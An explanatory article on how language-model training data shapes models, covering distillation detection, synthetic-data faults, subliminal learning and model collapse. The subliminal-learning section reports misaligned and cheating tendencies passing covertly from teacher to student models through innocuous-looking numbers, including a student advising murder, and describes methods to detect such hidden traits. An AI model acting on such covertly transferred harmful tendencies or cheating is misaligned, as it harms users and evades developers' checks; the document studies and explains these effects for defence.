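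If the forwarding allegation is true, a chatbot might also call itself Claude because it is passing on an answer from Claude. Running the model's published weights on one's own computers would rule this out, but testing it through the company's website would not.

A model can also pick up another model's habits indirectly, through a third company's model. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). If Kimi had picked up habits from Claude, Inkling could inherit them even if Thinking Machines had never prompted Claude. Anyone who used those habits to identify the source of Inkling's training data would then name Claude instead of Kimi.

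Web text therefore seems to better explain how common wrong names are, and distillation to better explain some cases where a model repeatedly gives the same wrong name. The explanations also overlap. In the tuning experiment, Olmo 3 had learned from web text which name belongs to which style, and a small amount of distillation led it to give that name.

### Looking for a teacher without asking

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for signs of a teacher in the probabilities a model gives to text. They need the suspected student and an earlier version of it, called the reference. They collect answers from several possible teachers and compute, for each answer,

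score = reference's loss − student's loss

where the loss is the average negative log-probability per token, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text. Suppose the reference has a loss of 1.6 on both DeepSeek-R1's and Claude's answers, and the student has a loss of 1.1 on R1's and 1.4 on Claude's. The scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so R1 is the more likely teacher. The comparison with the earlier version matters because some teachers' answers are simply easier to predict for any model.

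The method picked the right teacher out of four almost every time for 19 small models that the researchers had distilled themselves. One student's teacher was identifiable after 32 training examples. For all seven public models that other teams had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the method correctly picked R1 out of ten candidates. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. This is a serious limitation because several leading companies hide their models' full reasoning.

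Deciding whether any distillation took place is harder than choosing the most likely teacher. The researchers set a threshold for how far the top candidate had to lead the next to count as the teacher. Half of the test cases had a true teacher among the candidates. When the researchers chose the threshold without any examples from the teacher in question, it gave the right answer in only 60.5% of cases.

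They also applied the method to models whose history is unknown. DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which appeared two months later. OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model ranked near the top of the matches for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had no suitable earlier version of OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, and used the far older GPT-2 XL instead, so they place little weight on that result. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, describe all three findings as preliminary.

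The score measures how much better a model predicts a teacher model's writing than its earlier version did. A high score still wouldn't show how that writing got into the training data. People post chatbot answers online and publish whole datasets of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so a developer could pick up a large amount of such text from a crawl without ever prompting R1.

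## How does synthetic data made for training go wrong?

Good web text is limited, so developers also generate training text. A model can turn a rambling page into a tutorial or a set of practice questions, and the developer can inspect the result before training on it. Some faults still get through, including one kind that isn't visible in the text.

### What developers generate

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on a model trained on 25 trillion tokens, describes most of the usual methods of making synthetic data. Nvidia had a Qwen3 model rephrase pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots using five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also turned advanced mathematical pages into textbook sections, translated documents from nine languages into English and rewrote all its Python code. To create science questions with worked answers, Nvidia had a larger Qwen3 model write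 a graduate-level question inspired by a passage, then answer it without seeing the passage. This distillation of a stronger model produced 4.3 million examples, or 31.7 billion tokens.

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) disclose an even larger amount of synthetic data in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for their models, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web pages and 800 billion of code. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about two-fifths of it.

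Some developers train on synthetic data that another company generated. The Korean-English model in *KORMo* (2025) got about a trillion of its 3.5 trillion pretraining tokens from an earlier Nvidia synthetic dataset. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of a 12.5-trillion-token training set came from Nvidia's public collection, which contains both ordinary and synthetic text. A flaw in one company's data can therefore affect models from several other developers.

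### Which generated text helps

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared ways of rephrasing the same web pages. For each method, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half from original FineWeb pages with high educational scores and half from pages rephrased by a small Gemma 3 model. The table gives the average score on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and arithmetic.

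| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original pages only | 11.82 |
| With passages of "extracted knowledge" | 11.81 |
| With summaries | 13.01 |
| With paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| With tutorials | 14.30 |
| With lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| With varied question-and-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| With tables and a question about each | 14.83 |
| With mathematical word problems and solutions | 15.31 |
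| DCLM, the best ordinary web dataset tested | 13.77 |

Nearly every prompt improved on the original pages alone. Fewer beat DCLM, a well-filtered crawl, so a developer who already has such a crawl gains nothing from a plain paraphrase. The prompt mattered more than the size of the model that wrote the text. With the word-problem prompt, a 27-billion-parameter generator gave a score of 14.76, compared with 15.31 for a 1-billion-parameter one. A 270-million-parameter generator was too small and gave 13.80.

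Some of the gain may come from practice with the test format, since the 12 tests include word problems and several question-and-answer sets. Similarly, *RePro* (2025) found that question-and-answer pairs from a much larger generator helped with reading comprehension and world knowledge but gave a lower overall score than rewriting that stayed faithful to the original pages. The paper suggests that much of the gain from the pairs came from the generator's own knowledge.

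The benefit can also disappear when a developer already has good pages. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared 10 billion tokens of real web text, the same amount of questions and answers generated from it, and a mixture of the two. The average scores on six tests were 44.0, 44.1 and 43.9. The developers chose the real text because it gave slightly better results in mathematics and general knowledge.

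### Invented facts

A model that rephrases a page can follow the page, but the Qwen3 model Nvidia used answered science questions without the passage, so it had to rely on what it had learned. Nvidia describes filtering these answers for length and "model-specific idiosyncrasies", but doesn't describe checking them against known correct answers. The real error rate is unknown, but a hypothetical rate of 5% would have put 215,000 wrong answers into the training data.

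Pretraining raises the probability of each token in the text whether or not the statement is true, so a model learns a fluent mistake as readily as a correct answer. Rephrasing can also introduce mistakes if the model fills gaps in a page from memory. *RePro* trains its rewriting model with a reward for staying faithful to the page. The training also needs a reward for quality, because a model rewarded only for faithfulness would learn to copy the page, including its faults.

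After Nemotron 3 Nano had started training, Nvidia noticed that its quality classifiers were giving high scores to translated adverts and small talk. It used another model to filter the translated text again before publishing the dataset. This removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved test scores in an internal comparison. The translations were presumably fluent enough to look like good text, although they contained little worth learning.

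### Too little variety

A developer who sends the same prompt millions of times gets many similar texts, because a model favours its most probable continuations. The sampling settings can make this worse. A setting called temperature, τ, changes each probability p to

p^(1/τ) / (sum of all the probabilities, each raised to 1/τ)

Xie and Hu (2026) warn in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that low temperatures and other narrow sampling settings remove rare material from generated text. Suppose a model could open an explanation in three ways, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 88%, 11% and 0.5%, so the rarest opening appears about once in 222 texts instead of once in 20. The loss begins in the first batch and can compound over several generations of models.

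The same process produces stock phrases, since an opening that the model slightly favours can appear in a large share of the examples. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data show that verbal habits get into generated examples. Sun and colleagues found that a chatbot's style usually remains recognisable after rewriting, so having a second model rephrase the examples may not help much.

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that varied output matters more than consistent formatting, though the results for tables and word problems show that a repeated format is not always a fault. Nvidia tried to keep its science questions varied by sorting the source documents by subject and drawing from each field in turn. It also combined programming problems with ideas from physics, chemistry and mathematics. These methods widen the range of topics, but every answer still comes from the same few models and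 has their usual phrasing.

### Test questions in new words

To remove leaked test questions, the developers of the Metis-1.6 models used a common method called 13-gram matching, according to *Think Twice* (2026). It looks for any run of 13 tokens that also appears in a test, which catches copies but not rewordings. Take an invented test question:

"A baker makes 60 loaves on Monday and a third as many on Tuesday. How many loaves does she make altogether?"

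A model might turn it into this:

"On Saturday a florist sold 60 roses. Sunday's sales were only a third of that. What was the weekend total?"

The answer is 80 both times, and the solution is the same, but the two questions share no run of more than two words.

Reworded test questions can get into synthetic data in several ways. One of the two variants of Nvidia's method for combining programming problems disguises a competition problem without really changing it. If the original is also in a coding test, a search for matching text will probably miss the disguised version. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes training on an Nvidia dataset with "MMLU-style" questions written by DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam. The label may refer only to the format, but if the exam was in those two models' own training data, they could reproduce parts of it in new words without anyone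 intending it.

The possible effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a model can answer a share a of unfamiliar questions, a share q of the test has leaked, and the model gets a share b of the leaked questions right, then

score = (1 − q)a + qb

If 10% of the test questions leaked, and a model answers 95% of those and 60% of the rest correctly, it scores 63.5% overall. For the models above, the leak is only an inference from how developers made the data. Choosing data by its effect on test scores adds to the risk, because a dataset with leaked questions will look better than a clean one.

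### A love of owls, learned from numbers

In April 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. They call this subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it generate data consisting only of numbers. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers. When asked about its preferences, this student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time.

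A control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite gave the same answers only 12% of the time, so training on numbers in general can't explain the result. The result doesn't depend on a stray mention of owls either. In a close copy of the experiment, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, asked a teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything except such numbers and separators.

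Cloud's team also found the effect when the teacher wrote computer code. In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still picked up the tendency. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, the student gave that reply to a user who was fed up with her husband.

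The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. This suggests that the signal depends on the details of one particular network, rather than on a coded message about owls in the numbers that any capable model might learn to read.

### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud's team proved that if a student model and its teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem.

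The reasoning needs only a little algebra. Suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. For some input, such as a request for numbers, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's output changes when its weights change slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ_T. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

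Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ_T

where η sets the size of the step. The dot product of the two changes shows whether they point in similar directions:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never goes against the teacher's change, Δ_T. It goes partly in the same direction whenever that change affected the teacher's output on this input. If Δ_T was a small step that strengthened a preference for owls, the student's step also strengthens it slightly.

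In a model with only two weights, training the teacher to like owls might change them by (3, 1), so the first weight matters most for owls. If the model's numerical output equals the first weight plus twice the second, it rises by 5. When the student takes a step towards this new output with η = 0.1, its weights change by (0.5, 1). Its first weight has moved in the direction that made the teacher like owls, although the student was trained only to match a number.

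The argument doesn't hold for a student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's, for two reasons. The student's output differs from the teacher's in many ways unrelated to Δ_T, and all of these differences affect the training step. The student's first weight may also have no connection with owls.

The theorem covers a single small training step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines the effect over many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the ten outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised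 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

At each step, the researchers compared the student's update with one that would have improved its digit recognition. The two pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers removed this small shared component, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, though the student still learned to copy the spare outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the student learned to recognize digits through many tiny updates in the teacher's direction, at least in a network this simple.

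Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain why training a student model to copy one set of outputs also changes another set. Both sets depend on the same inner layers, which the training updates. Their theory predicts that more can pass to the student when there are more spare outputs, and that random noise works better than ordinary images because it activates more of the shared network. Their experiments support both predictions.

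### How a prompt becomes part of the student

In the owl experiment, the teacher got its preference from an instruction, so its weights hadn't changed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this case in smaller open models. They recorded a model's internal activity with an instruction to love an animal and with a neutral instruction. The average difference is a list of numbers called a steering vector, and adding it to the model's activity has much the same effect as the instruction to love the animal.

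Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they undid the change along the student's vector after training, more than half of the preferred-animal answers disappeared. A single direction therefore accounts for much of the effect, though perhaps not all. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) emphasises that students copy their teachers' individual activations more than any broader meaning.

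The vector also helps predict which traits will pass to a student. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to a Qwen model didn't make it prefer those animals, and students trained on numbers didn't learn to prefer them either. Vectors from different models match poorly because each model represents the same idea differently. When Blank and colleagues added an animal or emotion vector to an OLMo model, it became worse at predicting numbers from the corresponding Qwen teacher.

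The signal can be spread thinly across many lists of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable each list was under the teacher's instruction than under neutral instructions. This gap correlated only weakly with the effect of training on that list (0.05 to 0.27). When they sorted the lists into groups and trained on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its total effect rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Some of the rise comes from averaging, which removes noise. Still, a filter that judges one example at a time has very little signal to detect.

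### How far the effect reaches

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls how complex the addition can be. A Qwen student picked up a preference for cats most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles most strongly at rank 64, with weaker effects at much lower or higher ranks. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning in language models only with low-rank training.

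The student's new preference also depended on its system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. One student, trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, but in 12.9% when the prompt was empty. Another student, trained at rank 8 with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers with that prompt, but in only 0.9% with the Qwen prompt.

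These findings suggest that a hidden trait is less likely to survive ordinary use, but calling the whole effect an "artefact" goes too far, because the digit network didn't use LoRA and its student still learned. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the original GPT-4.1 experiment used LoRA.

Some later results involve behaviours unrelated to animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher switched to French after seeing a female name, and its student partly learned this rule from number sequences that contained no names or French. Another student picked up some of its teacher's tendency to cheat at chess. The students never matched their teachers. Some of these experiments also used the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, which carry much more information than finished text. The French experiment used 4.5 million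 number sequences when it relied on finished text alone.

The rule about matching models has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites a study in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. Such answers may contain subtle opinions or word choices that any model can learn from, which would make this closer to ordinary imitation. The student's new trait may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes becomes more likely to express a related trait, so a test for the teacher's exact preference could miss the change.

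### Looking for a hidden trait

Hu and colleagues try to find the trait before anyone trains on the data. If a teacher wrote a dataset under some instruction, then in theory no other instruction makes that data as probable, so their method, SALVE, searches for the instruction that best predicts the dataset. It first finds internal values that predict the dataset well, then has the model put them into words and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. In 20 runs on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, SALVE identified the animal 18 times. An earlier, similar method identified it 17 times, and seven other search methods never did.

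SALVE could also identify the trait in data that did not pass it on to a student in normal training. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that a student would change. The theory also assumes that the trait came from an instruction, and a habit that a teacher acquired during training may be hard to express as one.

Egan and colleagues look for the trait after training instead. They fine-tune the same model separately on several kinds of data from one teacher, such as code and number sequences. Each dataset teaches different skills, but a hidden trait should push the weights in much the same direction every time. Let Δ̄ be the average change in the weights and S a matrix of how much the changes vary between datasets. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

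S⁻¹Δ̄

which favours directions that all the datasets share. Exaggerating this direction made a model bring up the animal in unrelated answers, which revealed the trait to researchers who had given the method no hint of it. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to judge the result. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reads traits from the student's weight changes alone, without access to the training data.

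Prevention is easier when a developer knows which trait to look for. Liu and colleagues penalised a student model during training whenever it moved too far in the direction of a known trait. The share of malicious answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

### What the usual checks miss

Code is the easiest synthetic data to check. Nvidia tested its rewritten Python files for syntax errors and ran them through Pylint, a program that looks for poor style and likely mistakes. Neither check shows whether the code does what its user wanted. Running tests on the code reveals more, but only about the behavior those tests cover.

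For mathematics, developers can discard worked solutions with a wrong final answer, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) does in its experiments. This check looks only at the answer, so a solution that reaches the correct result through faulty reasoning will pass. A correct solution from a teacher model with a hidden trait may also pass. Open questions in history or medicine often have no answer that a program can verify, and invented facts are hardest to catch there.

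Many developers then use another model as a judge. The judge can share the mistakes of the model that wrote the data, particularly if both come from the same model family, and it can add its own. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own texts, each scored by a judge that had a hidden trait. In some settings the student picked up the trait through the scores alone, so a developer would not have found the source by inspecting the texts.

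Using several teachers dilutes the habits of any one of them. Choosing a teacher from a different family should also greatly weaken subliminal learning, so the effect is a bigger concern for a company that trains a model on answers from its own earlier versions. But different teachers may have learned the same false claim from the same web pages. Different developers also use some of the same synthetic data. *Motif 3* and *EngGPT2* describe models from two companies that were trained on the same Nvidia collection of questions and answers, much of it written by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models.

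## Why does training on a model's own output degrade it?

When models are trained on the output of earlier models, faults can build up over generations and cause model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a degenerative process in which generated data pollutes the next generation's training set, so that later models misrepresent the original data. In early collapse, a model loses rare material. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less.

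The mechanism is easiest to see when each generation of data replaces the last. A developer trains a model on human data, has it generate a dataset of the same size, trains the next model on that dataset alone, and repeats. Keeping the old data changes the outcome, as the next section explains.

### How a rare fact disappears

Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 states a certain fact, and that the first model has learned this frequency exactly. The model then writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them states the fact is

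(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model learns by counting, it gives the missing fact a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. In the other 63% of cases the fact survives, sometimes with two or three mentions instead of one. These extra mentions don't make up for the losses, because a fact that gains them can still disappear in a later round.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out the odds over many generations. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, the chance that it still occurs in the k-th generated dataset is about

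1 − e^(−λg_k), where g₁ = 1 and each later value is g_(k+1) = 1 − e^(−g_k)

The value of g_k always lies between 1/k and 3/k. The table shows the resulting chances of survival when the dataset is much larger than the number of mentions.

| Mentions in the original data | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

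By the same formula, a common word with 1,000 mentions has an even chance of surviving about 2,900 generations. But Shumailov and colleagues show that if the process runs long enough, the whole dataset always ends up as copies of a single item. An item's chance of being the last one left equals its share of the original data.

Unlike the simple counting model in the example, a real language model gives some probability to every possible sentence, including ones it has never seen, so a lost fact could reappear by chance. But a fact with a tiny probability will still be missing from most later datasets.

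### How variety shrinks

For a second, numerical example, suppose that adult heights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100. Each generation draws 100 heights from the previous model and fits a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance between the sampled heights and their own mean. A sample's own mean always fits it at least as well as the true mean does, so these distances come out slightly too small. For a sample of n heights,

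expected fitted variance = (n − 1)/n × previous variance

With 100 heights, the factor is 0.99. After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm. The model's mean also drifts because every sample's average is slightly off, and by then it has typically moved about 8 cm from 170 cm.

Statisticians usually correct the variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the average variance over many runs correct, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero, because the errors multiply. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original, so rises and falls of equal size produce a net loss. Leaving the bias uncorrected makes the shrinkage worse, according to *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models*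 (2024).

Larger samples slow this process. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With 10,000 heights per generation instead of 100, the expected variance after 100 generations would still be 99% of the original. Since developers train language models on billions or trillions of tokens, chance losses alone should take a very long time to do serious damage. But experiments with real models have found damage within ten generations, so another cause must usually be involved.

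### Errors that more data can't fix

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to errors from finite samples, limited models and imperfect training. Finite samples cause the losses in both examples above.

A model that is too simple for its data will misrepresent it, however much data there is. If a developer fits one bell curve to the heights of toddlers and adults together, the curve peaks in between, at a height that few people in the data have. On its own, this error happens only once, because a second bell curve fitted to the first one's output can copy it perfectly, but it can keep growing when combined with the other kinds of error.

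Imperfect training is a fault of the learning procedure. Even with unlimited data and a model large enough to represent it, the usual training methods may favour some patterns over others. The next generation of models then learns from text in which those patterns are too common.

The settings used to generate text can do damage much faster. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 cut the frequency of an opening from the correct one text in 20 to about one in 220. If the next model learns that frequency exactly and the developer samples from it at the same temperature, the opening appears in only about one text in 39,000. A larger dataset would not help, because the temperature setting causes the loss, not chance.

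### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues first released their results in 2023 and published them in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens after each block, and used the results as the next generation's training set.

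A model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text measures how uncertain it is about each next token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after it was fine-tuned on the real articles. Training on generated text raised the score by 20 to 28 points over the generations. That was still well below 115, so the later models had learned a good deal about Wikipedia's style.

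The text deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later generations wrote more text that the first model was very likely to generate, along with some that it would almost never have generated. The models were losing variety while adding new errors.

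Repetition alone did not explain the decline. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases, the models produced less suitable words instead, and perplexity doubled.

In another version, each generation's training included a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, which may account for some of the difference.

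The method of generating text probably made the collapse faster. The researchers used beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and so avoids rare wording. They also tested only one small model, citing the carbon emissions from training larger ones. The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but it is a poor guide to how fast collapse would happen in a commercial one.

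Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran similar tests on image generators. They compared training on synthetic images alone, with a fixed set of real images added, and with new real images added in every generation. They retrained the models from scratch each time, and only adding new real images prevented the decline, according to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024).

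Alemohammad's team called the problem Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease, which spread among cattle that ate feed made from other cattle. The images could lose either quality or variety. Image generators have settings that make each picture more realistic but reduce variety, and a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls using them "cherry-picking". A developer who checks only whether individual pictures look good could therefore miss the loss of variety.

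### Facts, bias and code

Later experiments tested for damage that perplexity might not reveal. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025), Keisha, Wu and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. They then tested it on 500 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, covering history, geography, religion and general facts.

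With 25% or 50% synthetic text, the model kept giving neat, confident answers, but more of them were wrong. At first it correctly answered that the Spanish in America wanted to expand their territories, with a probability of 99.9%. By the sixth generation with 25% synthetic text, it answered that they were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 93.6%. With 50%, the same error appeared by the fourth generation. With only synthetic text, the model quickly went from wrong answers to gibberish, such as an endless phrase about "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms".

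The form of the prompt affected how soon accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When half the training text was synthetic, accuracy on a US history test reached that level around generation 6 if the prompt included worked examples, and around generation 8 if it asked for a short answer. The topic of the training text also affected how fast accuracy fell. Accuracy on questions about religion dropped by 0.84 percentage points per generation when models were trained on general Wikipedia text, but by 0.05 when they were trained on passages about religion.

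The study doesn't establish how much of this damage came from synthetic text, because it reports no run on human text alone. The Spanish example is also flawed, because Generation 0 should be the same unmodified model in every run, but the paper shows it answering incorrectly in the run with 100% synthetic text and correctly in the other two.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) included the missing comparison. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. In the main test, the model repeatedly wrote new endings for these biographies and trained on the results. They then asked the model to choose between two possible professions for each person in a separate set of real people, and measured how much its accuracy differed between men and women.

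| Result | At the start | After 4 more rounds on human text | After 4 rounds on synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between men and women, in percentage points | 13.2 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| MMLU score | 42.1 | 34.6 | 33.8 |

The gap was 19.4 points after the fifth synthetic round. Some stereotypes became much stronger. The model initially recognised female nurses 8.8 points more often than male nurses, and this difference grew to 42.8 points after five synthetic rounds. One would expect this if rare combinations, such as male nurses, were disappearing from the generated biographies.

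The control also shows that synthetic text did not cause most of the drop in the MMLU score, since the score fell almost as far with human biographies. That part of the drop looks more like catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. Xie and Hu distinguish this from model collapse, and it can happen even when people wrote all the new text.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. In the first synthetic round, the gap rose to 15.8 points while the MMLU score barely changed, which supports their claim. They also found that perplexity kept improving, but this is weak evidence because they measured it on each round's own training text, which probably became easier to predict as it became more uniform. Bias also didn't always keep growing. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked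 at 18.8 points and then fell to 13.5 as the model became worse at the task in general.

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested whether filtering generated code prevents collapse. They trained each of four coding models for five rounds, using 5,000 of the model's own programs in each round. They compared using no filter, an external filter such as a test of whether the code compiles, and a filter based on the model's own scores. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval+ programming problems each model solved, using the best result for each type of filter.

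| Model | At the start | No filter | External filter | The model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended far below its starting point. The Qwen model did so even though the compilation check meant that 90% of the selected programs would run, up from about a third.

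When a model scored its own programs as good or bad, the scores could rise while its results on the benchmark fell. Song and colleagues prove that this kind of filter fails when a model gives the same score to everything it tends to write, because selecting programs by that score is then no different from selecting them at random.

Their results only partly support their conclusion that stable recursive training needs external checks. The models' own scores gave the best result for three of the four models on this benchmark, though not on a second one. The external filters did not prevent the decline either, but none of the filters in the main experiments tested whether a program gave the right answers, which would be a much stronger check. The main experiments also did not train any models on human-written code, so some of the decline may again come from repeated fine-tuning.

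### When every text gets the same random numbers

*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) describes one of the experiments in which outputs quickly lost variety, until only a handful of distinct ones remained. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that an ordinary software fault can cause this kind of fast collapse.

Language models usually choose each token partly at random. The random numbers come from a program that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can repeat their experiment exactly. In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, setting one seed for a batch of prompts gives every prompt the same random numbers at each step.

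To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and picks the largest result. A token with an unusually small number therefore has a big advantage. If a token has probability p and random number x, its chance of winning, averaged over the other tokens' numbers, is

e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

A token with a probability of 10% should appear at a given position in about 10% of texts. But if its random number happens to be 0.05, its chance of being chosen rises to 64%. When prompts share a seed, this happens in every text where the token has a similar probability, whatever the text is about. Separate random numbers for each prompt would limit the effect to one text.

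The next model trains on a dataset in which this token is far too common at that position. Suppose that training raises its probability from 10% to 30%. If the developer uses the same seed again, the token gets the same favorable random number, and its chance of being chosen rises to 89%. Each generation amplifies the random bias of the previous one. The paper's title refers to soldiers who break step on a bridge so that their marching doesn't make it swing.

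Liu and Han tested this by having small models continue Wikipedia passages. In each generation they kept 2,100 of the continuations and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. The table gives the results after three generations for two models, both of which started at 0.98 or higher.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
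|---|---|---|
| One seed for all prompts, the same in every generation | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| One seed for all prompts, new in every generation | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| A separate seed for each prompt, the same in every generation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A separate seed for each prompt, new in every generation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Variety fell rapidly only when the seed was both shared and reused across generations. Seven models from five families lost most of their variety under these conditions but kept it with separate seeds. Changing the shared seed in every generation only partly solved the problem. In longer runs, a single phrase still spread to 15% of one model's texts and 30% of another's.

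Correcting the seeds afterwards did not fully repair a damaged model. After three generations with the repeated seed, one phrase appeared in every text that StableLM-2-1.6B produced. When the researchers then gave each prompt its own seed, variety recovered to 0.82, but the phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts because the model had learned it.

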